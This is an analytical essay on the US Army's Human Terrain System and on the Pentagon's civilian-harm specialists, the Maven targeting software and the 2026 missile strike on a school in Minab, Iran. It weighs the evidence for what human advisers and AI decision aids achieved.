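Steve Fondacaro, then an army colonel, tested the prototype in Iraq in autumn 2005. *Reflections on the Human Terrain System during the First 4 Years* (McFate and Fondacaro, 2011) reports that he thought it would become "an expensive footrest", because brigade staffs already had more gadgets than they had time to learn. Officers also knew too little about Iraq to judge whether an entry was right or what to do about it. Better data would not have solved that, and Fondacaro concluded that brigades needed social scientists on their staffs. McFate and a colleague, Andrea Jackson, had made a similar proposal in 2005, for an organisation that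 could do research in a war zone, train soldiers and advise commanders.

A small army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, drew up the first plan, which Kipp, Grau, Prinslow and colleagues (2006) set out in *The Human Terrain System: A CORDS for the 21st Century*. CORDS was an American pacification programme in the Vietnam War. The office wanted the teams to build up research slowly for an open database, but Fondacaro, who became the programme's manager, wanted them to advise brigades directly, and his approach prevailed.

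### Inside a team

The original plan gave each brigade of about 3,000 soldiers a team of five: a leader, an anthropologist or sociologist fluent in the local language, a regional specialist, a research manager and an analyst. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) reports that teams in the field had between five and nine people. One or two were academics, and the leader was usually a serving or retired officer.

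The first team joined a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division in Khost, eastern Afghanistan, in February 2007 and started work in the brigade's intelligence office. The brigade's commander, Colonel Martin Schweitzer, later called putting the team there "dead wrong". Its research became too highly classified, it had less contact with the rest of the staff, and it risked getting drawn into choosing targets. McFate and Fondacaro thought a team fitted better in the effects cell, the part of the staff that plans non-lethal work such as repairs and farming projects.

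Acceptance also depended on how useful an adviser was beyond giving advice. A social scientist who served with a small special-operations unit told Sims that soldiers on a six-person patrol had to know that the civilian could hold their own. Once they knew this, the adviser could take a short proposal to the commander and get an immediate decision. An adviser to a brigade had to get ideas through a much larger staff.

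Teams also had remote support. *National Security Project*, a page by NSI, one of the programme's contractors, lists a research centre in the United States, a network of outside specialists and a software toolkit called Mapping the Human Terrain (MAP-HT). The toolkit revived part of the original database. Teams would use it to store and analyse what they learned, so that the next team or brigade did not have to start again.

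McFate and Fondacaro count the toolkit among their achievements because it grew from a prototype that didn't work into an accredited system used in both countries. But accreditation doesn't show that anyone relied on it. Price judges it unsuccessful because it was cumbersome and did not connect to the army's main intelligence system or to Palantir, the software the Marines used. A staff officer working in either system would not have come across a finding stored only in MAP-HT. Like its predecessor, the toolkit gave busy people one more place to look. According to Sims, a general military reporting database became critical to circulating the teams' work.

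### A question about one district of Baghdad

In February 2008 Nicholas Krohley joined a brigade in eastern Baghdad as its team's social scientist. He told Sims that the team had no clear mission beyond making itself useful. In Tissa Nissan, one of the brigade's three districts, Iraqis were killing one another and the police, roadside bombs were killing Americans, and the local government barely met. The brigade needed to know why this district was so violent when the area around it was relatively calm.

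Krohley knew a good deal of Iraqi history, but that was not enough to explain a single district in a particular year. The team leader stayed at headquarters, while the others lived with companies, the smaller units based in the neighbourhoods. The best Arabic speakers often worked alone. Some team members were in touch with Krohley only about once a month.

The team started by interviewing American soldiers, some of whom had been in the area for nearly two years, and wrote a four-page profile of each neighbourhood. Where the soldiers disagreed or knew nothing, the team wrote questions for residents. Krohley then listed where they might find people who could answer, such as at council meetings, at police posts and among groups that came to ask the Americans for money.

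In the summer a new decree banned Iraqis from keeping weapons at home, and Krohley went along as soldiers and Iraqi police began searching house to house. He had about ten minutes to talk during each search, and there could be 30 or 40 searches a day. At first he wasted many of these conversations listening to complaints about power cuts or explaining the programme. He did better when he began with what he already knew about how the neighbourhood had been settled and asked who had moved in or out. Baghdad was in a sectarian civil war, and no census could show where people had gone.

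Krohley combined the team's notes into fuller profiles for the brigade. Sims credits this kind of interviewing with showing the staff which groups people identified with, and so how best to fight the insurgency. Sims describes a gain in understanding but doesn't identify an order that the commander would have written differently without the profiles.

In E-International Relations (2013), Michael Davies, a co-author of a National Defense University study of the teams, describes two cases that are more closely tied to decisions. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with them. Another found that the army's purchases of building material for a base had raised prices so much that local people thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Both findings led to changes in procedure across the command.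 Neither adviser was an expert on Afghanistan, so they seem to have contributed mainly the time and skill to ask about things that soldiers had overlooked. Davies gives no figures for harvests or prices afterwards.

### A squirt gun and a forest fire

The army designed the teams to give brigade staffs in-depth analysis. But according to Davies, units too often used them to compile village profiles and ask basic questions about who lived in an area. One commander compared this to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire".

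One analyst in Kandahar province went out with patrols two or three times a week, for half a day each time. At three trips a week, a team would have needed more than six months to visit each of the 86 districts in Schweitzer's area once, and most districts contain many villages.

Teams did this work because the brigades lacked the basic facts. Military intelligence offices had trained their analysts to find the enemy. Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, and two colleagues complained in 2010 that battalions rarely combined the information about the population available from their own patrols, aid officials and opinion polls. Flynn wanted soldiers to do more of the collecting so that the social scientists could interpret the results. Davies cites one unit in Afghanistan where a company's own intelligence staff collected such information successfully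 with a team's help. A few experts can improve the work of thousands of soldiers this way, as the Shanghai pharmacists did for doctors by revising the software's rules.

### From five teams to 26

In 2006 the Pentagon's organisation for countering home-made bombs gave the programme about $20 million to try out five teams over two years. The first team had been in Afghanistan for two months when commands there and in Iraq filed urgent requests for more. By May 2007, before the trial could produce a result, the army had ordered the programme to supply 26 teams. McFate and Fondacaro called this "catastrophic success" because they could neither refuse the order nor slow it down.

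When the two founders left in 2010, the programme had grown to 30 teams, more than 530 people and $150 million a year. That is about $5 million a year per team, including training and management. In *Turnaround*, a largely favourable account of the programme's later years, Green (2015) puts the total cost at almost $800 million.

The planners had assumed they could find ten social scientists with doctorates and five experienced regional experts for the first five teams. Even that was optimistic, because few academics spoke the languages, had done fieldwork in either country and were fit enough to live with a combat unit. There weren't nearly enough of them for 26 teams. Green reports that the programme hired many people without an interview, at salaries of $250,000 to $400,000 a year. It got some excellent people and others who were completely unqualified.

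Training lasted four to five months. Recruits studied research methods and military ranks and took short courses on Iraq or Afghanistan. They also learned structural functionalism, a model from mid-century sociology that treats society as a body whose parts all help keep it working. Most anthropologists considered it outdated, but McFate defended it as a rough guide for people new to the subject. For the final exercise, the trainees pretended Kansas was a conflict zone and interviewed people in and around Leavenworth, including a young woman making smoothies at a gym.

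The reporter Vanessa Gezari watched that exercise and later visited teams in Afghanistan for Newsweek (2013). One team member, whom officers called a cultural expert, did not know who the Hazaras were, though they are one of the country's main ethnic groups. A newly arrived social scientist asked why the Taliban didn't put their threatening letters in people's mailboxes, though Afghanistan has almost none. Another, whose doctorate was in theology, handed out pain cream, cough drops and motion-sickness tablets to villagers who took her for a doctor. Gezari thought about half the team members she met should never have been there.

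These advisers lacked the knowledge shared by the Afghans they were supposed to explain, and many also lacked the knowledge shared within the brigade. Some learned. The man who hadn't heard of the Hazaras wrote to Gezari a year later that he could now tell them from Pashtuns. But the analyst in Kandahar didn't think he was an expert, even though he spoke some Pashto. "I go to Afghanistan for half the day and I come back," he told her. He spent the rest of his time on an American base.

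### Deaths, pay cuts and reforms

Attacks killed three of the programme's social scientists. Bombs killed Michael Bhatia in Khost in May 2008 and Nicole Suveges in Baghdad the following month. In November 2008 a man whom Paula Loyd was interviewing in a village west of Kandahar set her on fire, and she died of her injuries in January 2009. A teammate shot the attacker dead. Until at least late 2010, according to Gezari, the programme gave its recruits no firearms training and hardly any survival training. Embedded experts were useful because they could talk to villagers, which was the only way to learn about a village's disputes, but doing so also put them in danger.

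The programme then lost more than a third of its deployed staff through a change in their employment terms. A new agreement between the United States and Iraq placed American contractors under Iraqi law. Managers feared arrests, so they gave all 150 or so team members until 31 May 2009 to become government employees or go home. Pay fell to between $180,000 and $300,000. World Politics Review's *War is Boring*, a report from Kandahar, described a programme scrambling to recover from the deaths and a "disastrous" pay cut.

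Serious reform began in mid-2010, when the army abolished the programme manager's post and put a serving colonel, Sharon Hamilton, in charge. Her staff wrote rules for pay, leave and travel, tightened hiring, and dismissed people who did no work. The share of recruits who dropped out of training fell by 61% between 2009 and 2013. Pay for a team leader fell from about $400,000 in 2008 to about $200,000 in 2014.

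Green concludes that the later teams were cheaper and more capable. The savings are clear, but the evidence for capability is an internal survey from 2014, in which almost all the commanders and staff officers agreed that the teams' work was relevant and helped them make decisions. Green concedes that no verifiable measures exist for 2008, so the survey can't show how much the teams improved.

### What 28 commanders can tell us

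The most influential evidence for the programme came from Schweitzer, whose brigade was the first to use one of its teams. He credited the team in Khost with reducing his brigade's combat operations by 60% to 70%, and estimated that the number of districts supporting the Afghan government had risen from 19 to 72 out of 86. In the best-known example of the team's work, it noticed that the area had unusually many widows who depended on their sons, and that young men with no other work were joining the insurgents for the pay. Soldiers then set up job training for the widows.

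Advice of this kind could well have helped, but the 60% was one officer's estimate, and Sims objects that people presented it as fact. Nobody compared the brigade with a similar one that had no team, and much else changed in the province that year. The number of operations is also a poor measure of safety, because the commander decides how many to launch. A colonel who has come to favour talks over raids will order fewer raids, whether or not the province has become safer.

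By 2009 the House Armed Services Committee had recognised that its evidence about the programme was anecdotal. It ordered an independent assessment, as Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009) reported. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, completed the assessment in November 2010 with little cooperation from the army command that ran the programme. It found that the Defense Department did not have enough staff with the necessary skills, and that very few team members were anthropologists. Most of the commanders its researchers interviewed valued their teams.

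Three other groups of researchers interviewed commanders. A group from the military academy at West Point went to Iraq in 2008 and interviewed some commanders who had a team and some who didn't. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another government-funded research centre, interviewed 19 commanders in Afghanistan for a study in 2011. Davies and his colleagues at the National Defense University interviewed nine and added the institute's 19, for a total of 28. Davies reports that a large majority considered their teams effective and that some wanted one for every company.

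Twenty-eight is a small sample for a seven-year programme in which each new brigade brought a new commander. The main problem, though, is that a satisfied commander may have made the same decisions without the programme, and a larger survey of the same kind wouldn't have solved that. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to effect among the Forest Service's line officers and the health workers in Kano.

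Some commanders said that a team had changed their decisions. One whose brigade served in Iraq told the programme that the team's information had led his staff to switch from lethal to non-lethal solutions, and joked that he would use a platoon of infantry to stop anyone taking the team away. His account is better evidence than general praise, but he couldn't know what his staff would have chosen without the team. Sims also thinks that support for the programme from Defense Secretary Robert Gates and General David Petraeus may have led senior officers to speak more favourably of it. The National Defense University study found that commanders were less critical of the teams than the team members were.

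Price argues that commanders' continued support for the teams despite their cost suggests that the teams filled a real gap. But the money came from a central budget, so a brigade gave up little by keeping its team, and this makes the commanders' support weaker evidence.

Sims instead interviewed more than 20 people connected with the programme, including nine of its former social scientists but no brigade commanders. The interviews give a much better explanation of what went wrong. Advisers had trouble fitting into the staff's planning cycle, producing sound research in time, and making details about one village relevant to officers responsible for hundreds. Sims still concludes that the army should keep some capacity of this kind. But former staff, like commanders, can't establish how much their advice achieved.

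The army could have found out more at little extra cost. It could not fill 26 teams at once, so it could have drawn lots to decide which brigades got one first, then compared civilian deaths, attacks and the use of force in brigades with and without a team. Brigade staffs could also have written down their plans before a team briefed them and recorded any changes afterwards. That would have shown whether the advice changed the plans, though not whether it improved them.

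### Consent and harm to informants

In 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association called the programme "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". It objected partly because people in a war zone cannot freely consent to an interview with someone who arrives with soldiers. Krohley's best source of interviews in the summer of 2008 was house searches by soldiers and police looking for weapons. A family is unlikely to feel free to refuse an American's questions during such a search.

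The board also feared that the army would use what people told the teams to choose targets, so an informant might unknowingly help get a neighbour killed. Other critics added that people would see all anthropologists as spies. The association set up a commission, which concluded in 2009 that the teams' work did not meet the profession's standards for ethics or fieldwork. The following year anthropologists petitioned Congress to stop the funding, and six of the association's nine living former presidents signed.

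Fondacaro replied that the critics were asking for a guarantee that nobody could ever use a team's work to target anyone, and that most major works of anthropology could not meet that standard either. He also blamed the Fort Leavenworth plan for comparing the programme with CORDS, because many people associated CORDS with the Phoenix Program, which hunted down members of the Vietnamese insurgency. McFate and Fondacaro insisted their teams studied the population for non-lethal purposes, and Davies reports that teams refused when commanders demanded help with targeting.

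Researchers could do a good deal to protect their informants. Krohley's colleagues replaced names in their notes with labels such as "Source Number 1". Krohley did not claim to be neutral, but felt the work had been ethical and said the military never asked the team for anything improper.

Such protection was weak because it depended on the people in each team. A former team member who later helped to tighten the programme's research ethics told Sims that "plenty of teams" had gone "to the dark side". Another said it was always possible to pass information to the intelligence staff.

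Newsweek describes a team that did produce information for an attack. In autumn 2009, a Marine officer preparing to invade Marja, a Taliban-held farming area, asked the team to collect cultural information about it. The team leader interviewed an Afghan police sergeant who owned land there. The report covered where several Pashtun subtribes lived, but it also gave map coordinates for a house the Taliban had occupied and a Taliban commander's radio call sign. The leader told Gezari that the Marines saw no difference between cultural information and intelligence, and that in a way they were right. In another case, a Marine intelligence sergeant used a team's report on homosexuality among Pashtun men to shame a young man he was questioning, a harm that removing informants' names would not have prevented.

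By 2011 the army had moved away from the founders' distinction. The Human Terrain System's *HTS Director's Message* described the programme as "an intelligence enabling capability". The Marja report might have saved lives, since it also located a minefield and a bridge rigged with explosives. But villagers deciding whether to talk to a social scientist would want to know that their answers might go into such a report.

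### Whether soldiers should have done it themselves

Officers had a different objection. Ben Connable, a Marine major who spoke Arabic and had served in Iraq, argued in *All Our Eggs in a Broken Basket* (2009) that the programme was undermining the military's ability to understand other cultures. He wanted the services to treat culture as seriously as physical terrain and to teach it to their own people for the long term. Civilians hired for one war would take money and attention from that effort, and then leave. Klein worried that procedures might stop people from becoming expert, and Connable had a similar worry about outside experts.

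The programme's defenders replied that the brigades needed help at once. The army already had officers who specialised in foreign regions, but each needed three years of intensive training. Connable would have needed figures for what the services would otherwise have spent on their own training to show that the programme held it back. But his alternative seems workable. Pacific Standard's *Social Scientists Under Fire* describes a cavalry squadron in Afghanistan whose soldiers mapped local needs and rivalries as part of their daily work.

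Army Colonel Gian Gentile, a critic of counterinsurgency, went further and argued that the teams were ineffective and often lacked knowledge of the region. He also rejected the idea that civilian intellectuals working for the military could help win wars. Davies answered that Gentile had cited the biography of only one of the many hundreds of team members and had ignored every study that asked commanders for their views. This rebuts Gentile's evidence but doesn't prove that the teams were effective, because the studies mostly measured satisfaction. Davies did think it was fair to ask whether civilians should do this work, and he suggested giving the experts military training and a rank.

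### Closure

As the wars wound down, the teams had fewer brigades to advise. The last teams left Afghanistan in 2014, and the army closed the programme on 30 September that year. World Politics Review's *Pentagon's Decision to Cut Human Terrain System Short-Sighted* explains why hardly anyone in Washington fought for it. The programme had created few jobs in congressional districts and bought no expensive equipment, so politicians and lobbyists had little reason to defend it.

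The army kept an office called the Global Cultural Knowledge Network, staffed by an officer, three social scientists, a mapping specialist and an information manager. It preserved the teams' reports and could answer questions remotely, but the command responsible for it no longer had the support staff to send social scientists into the field. The specialists whom the US military began to place with its commands after 2022 had the narrower task of reducing harm to civilians.

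## Civilian-harm specialists and AI targeting software in the US military, 2022 to 2026

After 2022 the Pentagon began to hire civilian-harm specialists to work out which civilians a strike might kill and how to avoid killing them. In 2025 it cut most of their posts, while coming to depend on an AI-enabled system, Maven, to organise its targets. In February 2026 American missiles destroyed an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a base.

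### What the specialists did

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in a case of mistaken identity. A year later the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, a list of 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Under the plan, specialists joined the regional commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each part of the world. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon trained and supported them.

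Some specialists mapped where people lived around possible targets and which buildings, networks and services those people relied on, according to *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, a Just Security analysis from the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict. With such a map, a planner can see, for example, that bombing an electricity substation would also cut the power to a hospital.

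The specialists also examined individual targets. According to the NPR report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), the specialists watched who went in and out of a building to judge whether it was, for example, a headquarters or a school. They estimated how many civilians were nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would do.

In some cases the civilian-harm specialists argued against a strike. ProPublica (2026) describes them acting as a "red team", a group assigned to challenge a plan. For example, an analyst who already believes a building is a barracks may see a crowd at the gate as soldiers reporting for duty. A red team would ask what else could explain the crowd.

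After a strike, assessment cells in the commands reviewed reports of civilian deaths and looked for lessons. The people who choose targets rarely visit the site, so without these reviews they may never learn who was in the building.

### What the Pentagon built and what it undid

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its evaluation of the plan in May 2026. By February 2025 the Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy, revised its doctrine on targeting, opened the Center of Excellence and created posts for specialists in most commands. The evaluators rated six or seven of the plan's 11 objectives mostly complete (the report gives both counts) and the others partly complete. The "mostly complete" rating was generous, since it required only just over half of an objective's actions to be complete or nearly so.

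The programme had problems before it was cut. Its steering committee didn't settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and commands struggled to hire qualified people. Only a few commands had practised using their assessment cells. The commands' intelligence reports still lacked the new analysis of civilian surroundings, and the Joint Staff had not defined how certain analysts must be before positively identifying a target. A shared database of civilian-harm incidents was due in October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable.

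In February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the army separately proposed eliminating or shrinking the Center of Excellence. The army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, the army had stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and many specialists had left or moved to other jobs. An official at one command told the evaluators that the command had largely given up its specialists and their work by March 2025. An official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

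Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the Pentagon was complying, because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed, because the law also lists what the official and the centre must do.

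Accounts of the staffing cuts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* relies on people with direct knowledge of them, and Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, draws on an unreleased Pentagon report. These are the figures before and after the cuts:

| Source | Whole programme | Central Command | Center of Excellence |
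|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | just under 200, then about 24 | 16, then 1 | – |
| Fadel and Bowman | over 150, then about 24 | "all of their people" lost | – |
| Los Angeles Times | cut by about 90%, to fewer than 20 | 10, then 1 | – |
| Just Security | over 160, then about a tenth of that | about 10, then 1 | nearly 40, then 7 |
| Turse | – | – | 40, then 9 |

Some of the figures may count approved posts and others the people hired to fill them, and slow hiring would make those numbers differ. The count of nine for the centre includes two members of the military, which may be why another count gives seven. By every count, the programme lost more than four-fifths of its staff. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had said it needed at least nine specialists but had at most one left when the war with Iran began.

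### The commanders' advice

According to ProPublica, Hegseth had asked the commanders in early 2025 to choose between cutting 65% of the programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the option that preserved the most, and two asked instead to keep the whole programme. Central Command wanted to keep its full team of 16. Its leaders wrote that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", and that cutting it would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target.

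This is opinion, like the brigade commanders' praise for the Human Terrain System, but it deserves somewhat more weight because these officers had little to gain by exaggerating the value of a programme that the defence secretary wanted to cut. They still could not show how many deaths the specialists had prevented.

In March 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon did not agree. It could have counted how often a specialist's objection led a commander to drop or change a strike, then checked what was at the site. Keeping these records would have added little to the programme's cost, which was about $80 million a year before the cuts.

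The deaths since the cuts aren't enough to settle the question either. An American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, and the Pentagon's annual report confirmed the toll. That is a terrible record, but a major bombing campaign usually kills more civilians than a year with few strikes, whoever checks the targets.

Turse reports that the Center of Excellence was developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm assessments while it was losing staff. These assessments normally review damage that has already happened, so the assistant might help a small staff work through a backlog of allegations, but it would not replace someone who questions a target before the strike. The assistant may also be harder to use well because the Pentagon scrapped the database that would have held past cases in a standard form.

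The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* describes AI as the replacement for civilian-harm specialists. It quotes a defence official's claim that the targeting software Maven offers civilians a "better layer of protection". Whether it does depends on what Maven does and who checks its output.

### How Maven works

Project Maven started with computer vision software that learned from many hours of drone footage to pick out people and vehicles. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests about its role, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. Besides recognising objects, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines over 150 sources of data, which can include drone video, satellite images, radar and text, so that staff can see an operation on one screen, organise targets and coordinate attacks.

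Detecting an object is much easier than knowing whether to attack it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the British monitoring group Airwars, gives an example from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. The Maven software correctly detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, but somebody still had to judge who was inside it. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR that two friends had been driving him home from work. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

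In the process the military calls the kill chain, people work both before and after the software. Analysts supply information about possible targets, and Maven helps staff turn it into a list of recommendations. Imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and targeteers (who match weapons to targets) have traditionally helped review a target before a crew launches the weapon. Even with several humans in the loop, they may not check whether a building's database entry is still correct, because each may assume that someone else has.

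### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest explanation comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times. A Bloomberg investigation reported similar findings in very similar words, so it may be based on the same interviews.

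The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The site operated openly as a school, so recognising it did not require secret intelligence.

An American analyst noticed the changes at Minab as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database used for targeting, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Human Terrain System's toolkit had a similar weakness.

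The main database therefore still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military. Early in 2026, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the corps' naval division was a high priority. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

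In past conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how each one fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes. The administration also wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The reported drop from hours to minutes refers to preparing the list, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on later checks of the school.

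Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound, they made what Skitka calls an omission error. According to Palantir, the company was not responsible for spotting faults in the intelligence.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The officials blamed this partly on the staffing cuts and partly on a decision to leave the specialists out of planning and operations.

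### Would a specialist have caught the error?

The specialists might have caught the mistake because it was conspicuous and of the kind they looked for. Someone who watched the gate on a few school days would have seen children. Even a quick check might have helped, since ten minutes could be enough to compare an entry for a naval facility with a recent picture of a playground. At ten minutes per target, one specialist would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, while a team of 16 would need just over ten hours each.

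But the officials did not know whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. The command had also chosen to leave the specialists out, so even a full team of 16 might not have seen the list.

The bad entry was also years older than the cuts, and it stayed in the database while the programme was growing. Any checks the other reviewers made did not stop the strike. A specialist who relied on the same database, or who had time to examine only the targets that others had marked as doubtful, could have missed the school too.

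Nobody outside the government can check the officials' account against the inquiry's evidence. The officials said they could share only part of what they knew, and people involved in a disaster may prefer an explanation that spreads the blame among software, staffing cuts and pressure from above.

The cuts and the decision to exclude the specialists probably removed a real chance of preventing the deaths, but to say that they caused the strike would be an overstatement. Estimating that chance would require a record of how often specialists had caught similar errors before. The Government Accountability Office's recommendation might have produced such a record.

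### Palantir's denial and the checks it added

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them in a way that differs from their description in the contract.

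This defence is reasonable but incomplete. If a database lists a school as a naval facility, a program that passes the entry on has worked as designed. But a tool can lead to mistakes without malfunctioning. It can make a list of old entries look like a new assessment and let staff process the list faster than they can check it.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The new functions have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that the software could have done some of the checking that staff expected of it, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was faulty.

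The protection the new checks give depends on how many bad entries they miss and how many false alarms they raise, but neither figure is public. If thousands of old but accurate entries set off warnings, hurried staff may dismiss the warnings, as doctors dismiss drug alerts. The checks also need access to the right information. Comparing the entry with recent images might have revealed the playground, but a check that searched only the main database would have missed the analyst's note.

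### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for a longer-term effect in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The analysis found no evidence that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date, from which the deaths per strike follow:

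| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum death toll rose to 3.2 times its earlier level. Most of the increase came from the number of strikes, which rose 2.4-fold, while deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). On its own, this is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap of roughly this size about a quarter of the time.

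The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the power to approve strikes moved from the White House to lower-ranking commanders. One would expect changes like these to bring more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI.

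Much of the increase in strikes appears to have happened by the end of 2017, when Maven had barely arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018. It also quotes a critic of the strikes saying the number had tripled since 2016. If that refers to the 2018 total, there were about 16 strikes in 2016, and around 60% of the rise between 2016 and 2018 had happened by the end of 2017.

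Maven could still have contributed. It is meant partly to help the military find more targets and strike them faster, so it could lead to more civilian deaths even if each strike is as accurate as before. A comparison of deaths per strike would miss this. Separating Maven's effect from that of the new rules would require knowing which strikes used it, which is classified. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the role of AI is almost impossible to establish from the available cases.

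Even the number of deaths is disputed. In February 2020 Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, while Airwars put the possible toll as much as 6,800% higher, according to The Intercept (2020). The command says the militant group al-Shabaab coerces people into making false claims and circulates old or doctored footage. Airwars' figures come from reports by local communities and others, so they could include false claims or miss unreported deaths.

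The Somalia figures are also a poor guide to Maven in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Later software may be far better. But the defence official's claim that Maven is a better layer of protection would need evidence of fewer wrongful strikes, which the Somalia record doesn't provide.

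### The unpublished inquiry and the proposal for 70 staff

The Pentagon began its inquiry into the Minab strike in March 2026, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that a related intelligence review was also late. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that sources told Bloomberg in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since.

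The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement. In October, negotiators were still working on a final text. Because the deadline would start only when the report was complete, it would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep describing the investigation as ongoing.

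United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The cuts also seem to have slowed the military's response to other reports of civilian deaths. In May, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether the command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and Cooper said it had not. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports and had matched only the Minab strike to American weapons. Just Security says this contradicts other groups' findings and the Pentagon's procedures for assessing harm. Fadel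 and Bowman's sources attribute many of the reported incidents in Iran to Israeli strikes, so the American total may be low, but a weekend is little time to establish that.

In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. Regional commands would get specialists again, and the Center of Excellence would move from the army to the Joint Staff, which would make it easier to work with the navy and air force. The commanders Hegseth had polled endorsed the plan, but he had not approved it by 31 August, and there is no sign that he has since. Colby argued in his memo that 70 people could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. Unless commanders also involve the specialists in planning, another school could end up on a target list without any specialist seeing it.

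## How to divide the work between expert and tool

If the Pentagon rebuilds its civilian-harm programme with 70 people, it will have to decide what they should do. They could judge each target before seeing what the software recommends, examine only the doubtful targets, filter the software's recommendations for the commander, or correct the database it relies on. Hospitals and courts that combine experts with decision aids face the same choice, and experiments on people working with AI offer some guidance.

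### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences in standard deviations so that it could combine tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

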